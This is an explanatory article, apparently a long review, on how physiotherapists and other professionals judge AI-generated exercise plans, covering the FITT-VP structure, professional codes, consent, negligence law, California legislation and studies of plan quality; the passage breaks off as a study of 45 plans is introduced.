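# Judging whether AI-generated exercise advice fits the patient

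## What AI-generated exercise advice is and who reviews it

AI-generated exercise advice is exercise guidance that a computer system writes for a particular person. It ranges from a ten-minute workout to a rehabilitation programme lasting months. Most of it comes from large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text, and often images, and write answers to requests. ChatGPT is the best known. People with heart disease, joint pain, diabetes and other conditions ask for such advice, and so do the professionals who look after them.

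An exercise plan sets out what exercise to do, how hard and how often to do it, and how to progress. It becomes a prescription when a qualified professional issues it. The reviewer is the clinician or exercise professional who judges an AI-generated plan before or while a patient uses it, and who is responsible for that judgement under professional codes.

### The six parts of an exercise plan

The American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM) publishes the field's standard guidelines, now in their twelfth edition. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* (Feng and Wang, 2026) uses the ACSM's definition of exercise prescription, which is designing and carrying out an individual programme, based on scientific principles, to match a person's health, fitness and goals. Professionals write such a programme in six parts, known as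 FITT-VP: frequency, intensity, time, type, volume and progression.

The plan below is for an imaginary 60-year-old with type 2 diabetes who does no regular exercise. Its final target follows the ranges for that condition in *Practical guidelines for exercise prescription in different clinical populations* (Komici, Bianco and colleagues, 2026). The gentler start and the size of the steps are illustrative.

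| Part | What it fixes | In this plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Sessions per week | Five |
| Intensity | How hard the patient works | Moderate: 12 to 13 on a scale of perceived effort running from 6 to 20 |
| Time | Length of a session | 20 minutes at first |
| Type | Kind of exercise | Brisk walking |
| Volume | Total amount of exercise | 100 minutes a week at first |
| Progression | How the amount grows | Five more minutes per session every two weeks, up to 30 minutes (150 minutes a week) |

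A full prescription would add resistance exercise on two or three days a week, with its own six entries.

Volume and progression were added later to an older formula, FITT. According to the rehabilitation review *Multimorbidity and Multiple Disabilities*, they were added because staff rightly started patients on the lightest load but then tended to leave them there, and at some facilities the exercise did too little good. Definitions of volume still vary. Komici and colleagues multiply frequency, time and intensity, while *Beyond FITT*, a paper on exercise and brain health, describes volume as usually frequency times duration. The table uses the simpler version, so its 150 minutes of brisk walking would count the same as 150 minutes of running.

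*Exercise intensity prescription in cardiovascular rehabilitation* describes intensity as the hardest part of an exercise prescription to set, because experts dispute how to measure it. One definition of moderate effort is 40–59% of heart rate reserve, the gap between resting and maximal heart rate. Suppose the 60-year-old has a resting rate of 70. The common formula for maximal heart rate, 220 minus age, gives 160 and a training range of 106 to 123 beats a minute. A second formula, 208 minus 0.7 times age, gives 166 and a range of 108 to 127. For a patient with heart disease, Komici and colleagues prefer the maximal rate reached in an exercise test, taken while the patient is on optimal medication, to either formula.

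A plan can cover all six parts of FITT-VP and still leave out something the patient needs. For example, Komici and colleagues advise that people with diabetes have a blood glucose of 90 to 250 mg/dL before exercising, but FITT-VP does not include a blood glucose check.

### The systems that produce the advice

General chatbots answer whatever the user types, so the content of the plan depends heavily on the request. The fitness writer Harry Bullmore, in *I used ChatGPT to plan my workout*, asked for ten minutes of beginner's exercise with no equipment. He got ten exercises, each for 40 seconds with 20 seconds' rest. Type and time were exact, but the session as he reports it had no weekly frequency, and progression amounted to harder versions of each move and the option of repeating the circuit. Feng and Wang got plans covering all six parts because they demanded them. Their prompt cast each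 model as a certified exercise physiologist following ACSM guidelines, supplied an invented patient's conditions, medicines and limitations, and listed the FITT-VP parts. (The specialists who scored the results found clear differences between the models, which Feng and Wang ran in April 2025 and which newer ones have since superseded.)

Chatbots can now use health data as well as what the user types. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect medical records and activity data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). One of OpenAI's sample screens shows ChatGPT recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, based on recent activity and a missed workout. OpenAI warns that connected records can be out of date and may, for example, still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

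A second kind of tool is built into software that the professional already uses, such as the patient record or a library of exercises. Medbridge, which sells software to physical therapists, advertises help with assigning a home exercise programme without starting from scratch. The gym equipment maker EGYM has a tool that proposes a training plan based on a member's assessment data and the machines available, which the trainer can then alter. Products like these usually combine a platform where the clinician builds the programme with an app where the patient follows it. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Usability of Exercise Prescription Apps for Professional Use*, examined the patient apps of six widely downloaded products in July 2024. All six specified frequency, intensity, time and type, but none gave any rule for progression, so someone has to supply one. The products may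 leave this to the clinician by design, but Wu and colleagues did not assess the clinicians' platforms.

Rule-based systems follow instructions that experts wrote in advance, so the same finding always leads to the same response. Many products combine such rules with machine learning. *Development, validation and effectiveness of a parents led neuromotor training module*, a 2026 trial protocol for children's movement training at home, describes a system that does this. AI software analyses a weekly video of the child, and a fixed table matches each finding to a change of programme. If movements vary too much, the child practises more repetitions at a slower speed. If performance is adequate in two submissions in a row, the task gets harder. If the tracking fails, the family records the video again and the faulty output is not used. A physiotherapist reviews the AI findings before the family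 hears any recommendation.

Other apps adjust a programme between visits, using data from the patient's exercise. The review *Machine Learning in Adapted Physical Activity* gives typical adjustments for a patient who shows signs of fatigue: cutting weekly sessions from three to two, intensity from 60% to 50% of predicted maximal capacity, or session length from 45 minutes to 30. Although each change looks modest, cutting both the number and length of sessions would reduce the patient's weekly exercise from 135 minutes to 60.

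### How a plan reaches a reviewer

In the simplest case, the professional reviewing the advice asked the AI to draft it. The American Council on Exercise (ACE), which certifies trainers, cites a 2026 industry report in which 52% of surveyed personal trainers said they use AI to help design programmes. A reviewer who wrote the request knows what patient information was included and what was left out.

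When a workplace tool proposes a plan unprompted, the reviewer may not know which data the tool used or how recent they were. The proposal also appears on the same screen the professional uses to issue the programme, so accepting it takes very little effort.

Patients also bring AI-generated plans of their own. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice, and of those who had done so in the previous 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (June 2026) reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for health reasons, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. Waiting lists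 add to the demand. Infobae's *Los médicos rehabilitadores alertan del uso de la IA para tratar dolencias* (2026) reports that patients in Spain wait about four months for public rehabilitation of joint conditions, and that many use ChatGPT for back, neck or knee pain while they wait. The reviewer of such a plan rarely knows what the patient told the chatbot, so it helps to ask to see the conversation.

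Sometimes an app has already started the programme, and perhaps changed it several times, before a professional reviews it. The reviewer can then also consider the patient's record of sessions done, sessions missed and symptoms since starting. How soon a professional sees that record depends on the service. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) sorts virtual services for joint and muscle problems into app-based exercise with limited involvement by a physical therapist, programmes that a therapist guides remotely, and products that supplement in-person care.

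Some plans never reach a reviewer. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 14% of recent users said AI health information of some kind had led them to skip a visit to a provider.

### Who the reviewers are

Physiotherapists, called physical therapists in the United States, assess movement and treat with exercise as a core part of their work. In the US they need a state licence, and the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) runs the national examination for it. World Physiotherapy, the global body representing 600,000 physiotherapists, sets out eight principles on AI in *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy*, which cover accountability and other topics.

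Clinical exercise physiologists train in exercise for people with chronic disease, so they may know more about dose than anyone else on the list. Their legal standing varies more from place to place. In most US states they hold a professional certificate but no licence, and other countries have their own accreditation schemes.

Doctors have the widest legal authority, since they can diagnose, order tests and change medication, but they often have little training in exercise. Komici and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of US sports medicine fellows, doctors in specialist training, said they had not been taught to write an exercise prescription. They also cite an Italian survey in which 93% of general practitioners regularly prescribed exercise, but only 24% assessed physical capacity or sent patients for assessment, and 15% put their recommendations in writing. Among physiotherapists,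 a Belgian study found that prescriptions for heart patients varied widely and often departed from European recommendations.

Fitness trainers usually hold a certificate from a private body such as ACE. They may design programmes and adapt them to a known condition, but ACE tells them not to diagnose or treat disease. It also tells them to refer the client when a question goes beyond their scope. Using AI does not widen that scope, even when the output sounds medical.

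The professions do not fully agree on who should be on this list. According to Infobae, Spain's society of rehabilitation doctors holds that a rehabilitation doctor must always prescribe and control therapeutic exercise, but physiotherapists in many countries prescribe it on their own authority.

### When exercise advice becomes a safety matter

Plenty of AI-written workouts need no clinician. To separate these from the rest, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, a review published in the journal *Healthcare* in June, propose three conditions that make guidance safety-relevant:

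- It sets an individual's dose or progression, through the FITT-VP parts.
- It governs decisions that touch on contraindications or rehabilitation, such as those about pain, cardiovascular risk, injury or frailty. A contraindication is a condition or finding that makes an exercise unsafe, either always (absolute) or unless someone takes precautions (relative).
- The patient is likely to follow it without a professional having meaningfully reinterpreted it first.

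Bullmore's workout came from a prompt with no details about the person exercising, so it probably meets only the last condition. The walking plan for diabetes meets the first two conditions whoever wrote it, but the last depends on how the plan reaches the patient and what the reviewer does with it. The plan doesn't meet the last condition if a physiotherapist asks for it as a draft and reworks it, but it does if the physiotherapist forwards it after a glance, because nobody has reinterpreted it.

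Pan and colleagues do not settle whether all three conditions must hold at once. They present the conditions as their own interpretation, based on a narrative review of 37 sources whose quality they did not formally appraise. The wider framework built on the conditions, which includes proposals for software design, has not been tested with patients or clinicians. The conditions are a reasonable way to sort cases, but nobody has yet shown that sorting cases this way prevents injuries.

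### Fit, reviewability and deference

Whether a plan fits the patient is really three separate questions, and a plan can pass on one and fail on another.

Exercise advice fits a diagnosis if the exercise is safe and useful for someone with that condition. Komici and colleagues advise people with severe diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, to avoid vigorous exercise. By that standard, a moderate walking plan would fit the diagnosis, but a later version with hard intervals would not.

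Fit to tolerance means that the advice matches the amount of exercise the individual patient can do and recover from without harm or a lasting rise in symptoms. Two people with the same diabetes diagnosis may have very different tolerances if one of them also has a knee that swells for two days after a 20-minute walk.

Fit to goals is whether the exercise gives the patient what they want from it. Someone who wants to get up from the floor unaided needs leg strength, and walking five days a week will do little to build it, however safe and comfortable the walking is.

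Reviewability is the degree to which a reviewer can see what a recommendation is based on and can change or reject it. The reviewer needs both abilities. If a trainer can edit every exercise but cannot see which assessment results led to them, the trainer can change the plan but cannot check it.

Deference means adopting a model's recommendation because the model gave it, without independently reaching the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues ask clinicians for "interpretive engagement rather than deference". The plan may not show whether a reviewer deferred, because that depends on how they reached the decision. A physiotherapist who examines the patient, works out a dose and finds that the software proposed the same one has agreed with it. A colleague who signs the identical plan because the software is usually right has deferred, even if the plan turns out well.

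## Who answers for the advice: professional codes, consent and liability

A physiotherapist who defers to the software is as responsible for the plan as one who checks it and agrees. Professional bodies in Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States all hold that a professional who uses AI in a patient's care is responsible for that care, even if the AI wrote the whole plan. They differ more on what patients should be told, and some have no power to discipline non-members.

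### Binding rules and guidance

Most of what these bodies have written about AI is guidance. The rules behind it are mostly older and seldom mention AI.

The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario, which regulates the profession in the province, updated its AI guidance in 2026. The guidance explains how existing standards on assessment, treatment and documentation apply, and the College states that it sets no new professional requirements. Physiotherapists must verify AI outputs before using them in care, and they are accountable for the accuracy of whatever they enter. One of the College's quick checks is whether the output makes sense alongside the physiotherapist's own clinical assessment, which means the physiotherapist must have done one. Someone who issued an unchecked AI plan would probably face a complaint about poor assessment or treatment, under standards that predate chatbots.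 In *How We’re Keeping Our AI Guidance Current in a Changing Landscape*, the College's registrar, Craig Roxborough, writes that physiotherapists already use AI in home exercise programmes to send reminders, gather updates from patients or guide the exercises.

Australian health practitioners answer to national boards, which work with the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra). Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* tells practitioners to apply human judgement to any AI output, even when the national device regulator has approved the tool. It also says they should read the product information to learn how the developer trained and tested the tool, and where not to use it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) makes clinicians accountable for all AI outputs that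 inform a clinical decision, which would include a draft that a physiotherapist heavily reworked.

The Australian Physiotherapy Association, the profession's membership body, added its own statement in August, *Use of artificial intelligence in physiotherapy* (2026). The association puts all AI use under the oversight of a registered physiotherapist and asks physiotherapists to stop relying on a tool if its outputs prove unreliable. Ahpra's guidance takes precedence if the two conflict.

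The Physiotherapy Board of New Zealand, which regulates the profession, compares AI to a textbook in *AI in Physiotherapy Practice*, saying that a physiotherapist cannot outsource responsibility for clinical judgement to either.

The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy (CSP), a UK membership body and trade union, publishes *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action*, which is unusual in naming AI-generated exercise plans. The CSP warns that these plans may be generic and miss the complexities of a patient's condition. Its 46 principles for physiotherapists include staying accountable for care decisions that AI supports, using only tools that match their competence, and remaining able to depart from what the AI suggests. Members decide for themselves which principles apply to their work.

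In *Artificial Intelligence Use at FSBPT*, Relling, writing as president of the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy, explains that American licensing boards regulate the licensee who uses AI, not the AI system. The federation's Model Practice Act, a template for state law, makes the physical therapist "fully responsible for managing all aspects" of each patient's care.

The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2025) announced that from 1 January 2026 it would judge complaints about conduct under a newer code for its members. The *Code of Ethics for the Physical Therapy Profession* separates enforceable standards from aspirational examples, and it mentions AI in only two of the examples, both about information that members give out. The enforceable standards still cover an AI-written plan. Therapists remain fully responsible for all their services, and anything they tell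 patients about who wrote educational materials must be true. On a plain reading, a therapist who passed off an AI-written exercise handout as their own work could breach the authorship standard.

| Place | What binds the physiotherapist | What guides their use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Physiotherapy Act, the College's code and standards of practice | The College's AI guidance |
| Australia | The national boards' code of conduct | Ahpra's guidance, then the Australian Physiotherapy Association's statement |
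| New Zealand | The profession's code and practice thresholds | The Physiotherapy Board's AI page |
| UK | Standards of the Health and Care Professions Council, the statutory regulator | The CSP's principles |
| United States | State law and licensing boards; for members only, the enforceable part of APTA's code | FSBPT's advice; the aspirational part of APTA's code |

Guidance can still matter in a dispute, because a board or court deciding what a careful physiotherapist would have done may well look at what the profession was advising at the time.

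### The comparison with a supervised assistant

The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario advises physiotherapists to bring AI into practice much as they would supervise a student or a physiotherapist assistant. The College of Physiotherapists of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence Guide for Alberta Physiotherapists* (2025) similarly compares AI to a "digital support worker", and concludes that physiotherapists cannot assign it a task in an area where they lack competence themselves. For example, someone who has never treated heart failure should not ask a chatbot for a heart failure programme, because they could not judge whether it was sound.

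The comparison applies to responsibility, since supervisors answer for work they delegate, but it is a poor guide to how closely the work needs checking.

Under APTA's code, a physical therapist assistant must tell the supervising therapist when a patient's condition calls for a change of plan, and must speak up when a task is beyond their knowledge or skill. A language model may produce similar warnings, but nobody can discipline it for failing to. If a good assistant raises no concerns, the supervisor has some reason to think that none arose, whereas the absence of a warning from a chatbot is much weaker evidence.

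APTA also requires therapists to delegate duties that match a person's credentials and competence. An assistant's qualification assures the supervisor of a minimum level of competence. A model has no such qualification, and its vendor can change it without the reviewer noticing. The Ontario college warns that performance varies between tools and patient groups, and over time. A physiotherapist who checked 50 plans in spring and found them sound may be using a different system by autumn.

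An assistant carries out treatment that the therapist has planned, whereas an AI writes the plan and the therapist carries it out. A student is a closer match because students draft plans. However, a student has usually met the patient, and the supervisor can ask what they saw and felt during the examination. A reviewer can also ask a model to explain its plan, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not reflect what led to the plan. A better comparison might be a written plan from a stranger who has never met the patient.

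### Disclosure, consent and refusal

Disclosure means telling the patient that AI is involved in their care, and consent means getting their agreement to it. A patient's agreement to an exercise programme does not count as agreement to the use of AI. The College of Physiotherapists of Alberta treats these two consents as different, though the same principles apply to both.

The College of Physiotherapists of Manitoba's *Guideline for Physiotherapists on the Implementation of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) gives the most specific account of what to tell patients. When AI supports a clinical decision, the physiotherapist should disclose how they used it, what it can and cannot do, and what safeguards exist against bias and error. They should also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, which is hard to do if they simply defer to the software. A physiotherapist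 who can explain a 20-minute starting point only by saying that the software chose it cannot obtain valid consent to the plan.

Australian health bodies disagree about when practitioners need a patient's consent to use AI. Ahpra wants practitioners to tell patients about AI use, but ties consent mainly to tools that need the patient's personal data. The Australian Physiotherapy Association wants documented consent whenever AI assists in care. If a physiotherapist asks a chatbot how to progress walking for a 60-year-old with type 2 diabetes and gives no identifying details, Ahpra's consent rule may not apply, but the Association's would. Obtaining and documenting the patient's consent would satisfy both.

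Relling notes that, under the Model Practice Act, a therapist needs the patient's written authorisation before passing confidential information to an uninvolved third party, for example by typing an identifiable history into a generative AI tool.

A case described by the FSBPT shows how badly a patient can react when a therapist does not disclose an AI tool. Meg, a data scientist in Louisiana, had seen the same physical therapist more than 250 times when she noticed unfamiliar software on his screen. It was an AI scribe, which records conversations and drafts clinical notes, and he had been using it for three months without telling her. State law allowed the recording. The vendor kept audio and full transcripts for up to ten years without removing identifying information, and the therapist could not answer her questions about any of this. The case involved clinical notes rather than exercise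 advice, but an app that collects a patient's symptoms and training data raises the same questions. According to the article, therapists should at a minimum disclose the tool, explain what data it collects and where the data goes, treat consent as ongoing, and let patients opt in or out.

If a patient declines AI, the reviewer still owes them an assessment and a plan of the ordinary standard, prepared without the tool. The Ontario college tells physiotherapists to have alternatives ready, and the Alberta college expects them to close the tool if the patient refuses or later withdraws consent. The CSP wants patients reassured that refusing will not compromise their access to care, although it qualifies the right to decline with "where possible". If an employer has built AI into the only available system, the reviewer should tell the patient and help them find care elsewhere if they want it.

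Disclosure law can be looser than professional guidance. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires certain healthcare providers to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, with instructions for reaching a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A physical therapist who reads an AI-written plan before it goes out may therefore not need to include a disclaimer under that law, but still have to give the patient an honest account under APTA's code.

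### How negligence law applies

A licensing board can discipline a careless professional, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue for negligence. In English-speaking countries the patient must generally prove that the professional owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused them harm.

Take a patient with diabetes and severe retinopathy, the eye disease for which vigorous exercise is inadvisable. An AI-generated plan progresses from walking to hard intervals, the physiotherapist issues it unread, and the patient bleeds into the eye. The physiotherapist was treating this patient and so owed a duty of care. (The answer is less clear when a physiotherapist glances at a friend's ChatGPT workout at a party.)

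Whether there was a breach depends on the standard of care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) defines it for doctors as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful and prudent physicians would ordinarily exercise in similar circumstances at the time. A physiotherapist is judged against a careful physiotherapist. If a careful physiotherapist would have read the plan and known about the retinopathy, issuing it was a breach.

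Causation may be harder to prove. Severe retinopathy can cause bleeding without exercise, so the patient would need evidence that the intervals probably caused it. A patient who never did the intervals, or did them without injury, normally has no negligence claim. A regulator could still act, because professional standards can apply to careless conduct even when it harms nobody.

The CSP describes liability for AI in physiotherapy as emerging and not fully established, so predictions about how courts will treat AI advice rest on these ordinary rules. In the conference slides *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a lawyer connected with the Federation of State Medical Boards, giving personal views, treats the choice to follow, check or override a tool's output as a standard-of-care question. On that approach, following bad advice is no defence if a careful colleague would have caught the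 error. It may be a defence if a careful colleague would also have missed it, for example because the tool displayed a false heart rate that looked plausible and matched the rest of the record.

A physiotherapist who rejects good advice is judged in much the same way. Suppose the software recommends a medical referral before exercise because the patient reported chest tightness. The physiotherapist dismisses the recommendation and starts the programme, and the patient has a heart attack. The recommendation is evidence that the physiotherapist was warned, so they need a clinical reason for rejecting it, but it does not become the legal standard just because it proved right. The patient would also have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the harm. If the physiotherapist had asked about the tightness, examined the patient and found a convincing muscular cause, the rejection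 might be reasonable despite the outcome.

Following the software does not guarantee that a clinician is safe from liability. Clinicians are in a stronger position if they had reasons for their decision, and a note made at the time is the best evidence of those reasons. The legal standard depends on what careful professionals do when the decision is made, so it could change. If most physiotherapists come to check plans with software, failing to do so might one day count as careless.

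An Australian case gives some idea of how AI-assisted work fares under questioning. Barry Nguyen, a physiotherapist who founded CliniScribe AI, describes it in the Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI and accountability in physiotherapy*, relying on press coverage. A woman asked a tribunal to increase her A$202,000 disability support package, and two physiotherapists supplied reports that they had drafted with AI. One report placed her in a "rural" area, though she lived in suburban Perth, and the physiotherapist who wrote it could not explain why. The other conceded that the software might have introduced phrases such as "minimum necessary". Both said they had reviewed their reports. The tribunal found the reports unreliable and refused her the increase, partly for that reason. This was a funding dispute, but a court hearing a negligence claim would ask similar questions, and "I reviewed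 it" would be a weak answer.

### Who shares liability, and what insurance covers

More than one party can be liable for the same injury. In the retinopathy example, the clinic might have switched off the software's alerts to save time, and a fault in the software might have stopped it reading the diagnosis. The physiotherapist's failure to read the plan would not excuse the clinic or the software's maker.

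Employers are generally liable for the negligence of employees in the course of their work. They can also be at fault themselves, for instance by choosing an unsuitable tool or giving staff no time to check its plans. Claims against a developer usually rest on negligence or product liability law. What the developer had to do before selling the software depends partly on whether it counts as a medical device.

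The CSP lists four parties who may be liable. App developers may be liable for malfunctions, and manufacturers for problems in product development, including problems with safeguards such as the ability to spot signs of serious disease when no human is involved. Practitioners may be liable for how they judge whether an app suits a patient and how they guide its safe use, and patients for not using it as instructed. The CSP does not present the list as complete, and employers, who are not on it, may also be liable under ordinary employment law.

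The CSP's professional liability insurance does not specifically address AI. The CSP treats AI use as within the scope of physiotherapy practice, which suggests that using it does not by itself put a member outside the policy, but this does not guarantee that any particular claim will be paid. The CSP does not explain how the policy would treat a claim that is mainly about faulty software, or one about a plan in an area where the member lacked training. Ahpra tells Australian practitioners to ask their insurer if they are unsure whether their policy covers the AI tools they use, and it would be sensible to get the answer in writing.

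### What California's new law requires

California came close to settling some of these questions with Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026) requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence.

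The law does not require clinicians to review every AI output. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a duty to ensure that the provider exercises independent judgement, but the statute protects only the provider's ability to exercise it. A clinic would be in trouble under this law if its software stopped therapists from editing a plan. It might not be if a therapist could have edited the plan but accepted it after a glance, though the therapist's own licence could still be at risk.

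Hospitals opposed an earlier version of the bill that required them to "ensure" that professionals exercised independent judgement. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert* argued that this made hospitals responsible for something only the clinician controls. The enacted wording, which refers to "reasonable steps" and "ability", largely addresses that objection.

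The duties the law places on employers may not cover many physical therapists. The law's definition of a group practice requires two or more physicians, and the Medical Board of California describes a clinic as an outpatient facility offering medical, surgical, dental, optometric or podiatric care. A private practice made up only of physical therapists may therefore be neither a group practice nor a clinic.

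Newsom vetoed a psychotherapy bill that would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated treatment plans. He also vetoed Assembly Bill 2575, which, according to Holland & Knight, would have barred retaliation against workers for relying, or declining to rely, on an AI recommendation. The bill would also have stopped developers, and organisations that select or deploy the software, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between their own fault and the harm. Newsom objected that the test for retaliation was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacked the expertise to judge standards of care. After the veto, developers and employers can still try the superseding-cause argument in California.

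The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that some states make clear that providers keep their independent judgement when they use AI, and that some require disclosure or consent.

### Whether it is fair to blame the clinician

Clinicians have good reason to object to all this, because they often cannot inspect the systems they answer for and may not have chosen them. Relling acknowledges that developers keep the data and algorithms behind many tools proprietary. The Alberta college, in its entry on AI treatment plans, states that clinicians cannot evaluate how the AI is functioning or whether it is making errors, but also that they must be able to spot inappropriate plans and adjust them. *Capitol Weekly*'s article on the vetoed bill, *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, reports a complaint that workers take the blame if they follow a machine's mistake and risk retaliation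 from employers if they override it.

The Alberta college's two statements conflict less than they appear to. Without knowing why software proposed 30 minutes of walking, a physiotherapist can still see that it is too much for a knee that swells after 20. The physiotherapist can read the exercise, dose and progression in the plan and assess the patient directly. This makes an exercise plan easier to check than a prediction of recovery time, which the clinician has little to test against. The argument is weaker when the error is hidden. If the software relied on an old medication list and did not display it, a physiotherapist who reads the plan carefully may still miss the problem.

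Clinicians can also refuse to use a tool they cannot check. APTA's code forbids members to stay in working arrangements that prevent them from meeting their professional obligations. Refusing or leaving is easier for a practice owner than for a new graduate whose employer requires the software. Even when the workplace imposes AI, the Ontario college holds physiotherapists accountable for how they use it.

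Opponents of the vetoed bill worried that a patient could be hurt and nobody would answer for the decision. One told *Capitol Weekly* that the bill would shield a clinician whose override harmed someone. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) was similarly concerned that the bill might hold only the employer accountable. Legislators then amended the bill to preserve the worker's duty to meet the standard of care.

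On balance, despite the objection, clinicians should still have a duty to judge whether a plan fits the patient, because only someone who knows the patient can do so. The objection is much stronger against holding clinicians liable for defects that only a developer or employer could have found. Another California law, Senate Bill 503, places some of that burden on developers. Holland & Knight reports that from January 2027, developers of clinical decision support (software that advises on an individual patient's care) must give the organisations using it documentation on its intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance. Therapists will still depend on their employers to pass the information on.

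### Fitness trainers

In most countries no statutory regulator oversees fitness trainers, so a trainer who gives a client a dangerous AI plan has no licence that can be revoked. The professional guidance described above does not apply to trainers either. A certifying body may withdraw a trainer's certificate, but in many places the trainer can keep working without one.

Negligence law still applies when a trainer uses AI. A court would generally compare the trainer with a reasonably careful trainer, who would be expected to recognise when a client needs a health professional. A trainer who used AI to write a rehabilitation programme for a torn tendon probably could not rely on lacking a physiotherapist's knowledge as a defence, because the mistake was taking on the work. Trainers should also check that their insurance covers both the AI tool and the kind of client, since a policy written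 for general fitness may exclude rehabilitation.

California's new law bars the organisations it covers, such as hospitals, from using AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in any clinical function that legally requires a licence. A hospital could not, for example, use software to guide an unlicensed trainer through giving a patient physical therapy. The law does not list ordinary gyms among the organisations it covers, but the state's licensing rules would still forbid the trainer to practise physical therapy there.

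## What AI-generated exercise plans get right and wrong

Reviewers responsible for an AI-written plan can check it better if they know where such plans usually fail. Researchers have tested several thousand of them and repeatedly found the same faults: exercises that are dangerous for the patient, needless caution, vague doses, weak progression, and different plans in response to the same request. There is good evidence that these faults exist but poor evidence on how often they occur, because in most of the studies experts or other AI systems read plans for invented patients, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

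### The 2026 systematic review

*The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published up to June 2025. In 11, experts judged written advice, mostly for imaginary patients. Seven looked at how people use AI systems, and in the other six, people did the exercise.

He and colleagues identified safety flaws in 14 of the 24 studies (58%). This is the share of studies, not plans, and the share of unsafe plans could be much lower or higher. Some of the 24 studies could hardly have found a flaw, such as one based on interviews with nine people with severe obesity about what they would want from a future AI coach.

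The review's broad definition of unsafe advice covers exercises that are absolutely contraindicated for the patient, hazardous techniques given without a warning, and the omission of necessary health screening. A sensible walking plan without a necessary screening question therefore falls into the same category as heavy deadlifts for someone with a history of a slipped disc.

One statement in the review was already out of date when it appeared. He and colleagues call current language models purely text-based and unable to assess how someone performs a squat or deadlift. Two of the models in their list of studies, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, accept images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also accepts video. A patient can now upload a clip of a squat and ask what is wrong with it. The rating studies described below cannot show whether the answer is good enough to prevent an injury, because they gave the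 models written cases. Unless the patient says otherwise, the safest assumption is that the model has never seen them move.

He and colleagues also propose a traffic-light scheme. Healthy people without symptoms may use a language model for ideas, people with controlled conditions may use one only if a professional reviews and approves the plan, and people with unstable or complex disease should not use one. The scheme leaves gaps, such as where to place a patient with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose over recent months) of 7.5%. Type 2 diabetes counts as controlled if HbA1c is below 7%, while "uncontrolled diabetes" is in the prohibited group.

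### Trials against human-made programmes

He and colleagues report in their abstract that AI plans did worse than human experts' plans in five of six head-to-head comparisons. But only three of the six trials in their table used a human-made programme for comparison, so the table does not support that count.

| What researchers compared with the AI plan | Participants | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
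| Weight training supervised by a personal trainer | 20 untrained men | Trainer |
| Human-made fitness programme | 87 students | Human programme |
| Human-made programme for athletic performance | 43 volleyball players | Human programme |
| Routine physical education | 30 blind students with flat feet | AI plan |
| No programme | 9 overweight students | AI plan |
| The same AI without access to reference documents | 10 swimmers | AI with the documents |

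AI plans lost all three comparisons, not five out of six, and the review's main text gives the correct figure. But the three trials had only 150 participants in total, all of them students, athletes or healthy untrained men. The AI plans came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The weight-training trial was also an unequal comparison, because the trainer supervised one group and adjusted its programme along the way, while the other group had only a plan from ChatGPT. The trainer's group made statistically significant improvements on every measure and the ChatGPT group on only one. With ten men in each group, however, a real improvement can easily fail to reach significance.

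In CNA's *AI can be a personal trainer in your pocket*, the exercise scientist Hunter Bennett says the human programmes had only a slight advantage in the other two trials. Those trials lasted five and ten weeks, compared with 12 for the weight-training trial, and Bennett warns that all three appeared in relatively low-quality journals. Accounts of the volleyball trial differ on what the human programme improved. Bennett reports a greater gain in jump distance but not in height, whereas He and colleagues report a higher two-legged vertical jump (p = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance).

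These results are weak evidence that a human writes a better plan, because they could be explained equally well by people training harder, or more sensibly, when someone watches and corrects them. None of the three trials tested having a physiotherapist issue an AI-drafted plan and then follow up with the patient.

### Three experts, 45 plans

In *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues tested plans for three invented patients of the kind a reviewer is likely to see: a man of 55 with type 2 diabetes, obesity and mild nerve damage; a woman of 70 with knee osteoarthritis and a previous fall; and a man of 60 recovering from colon cancer surgery.

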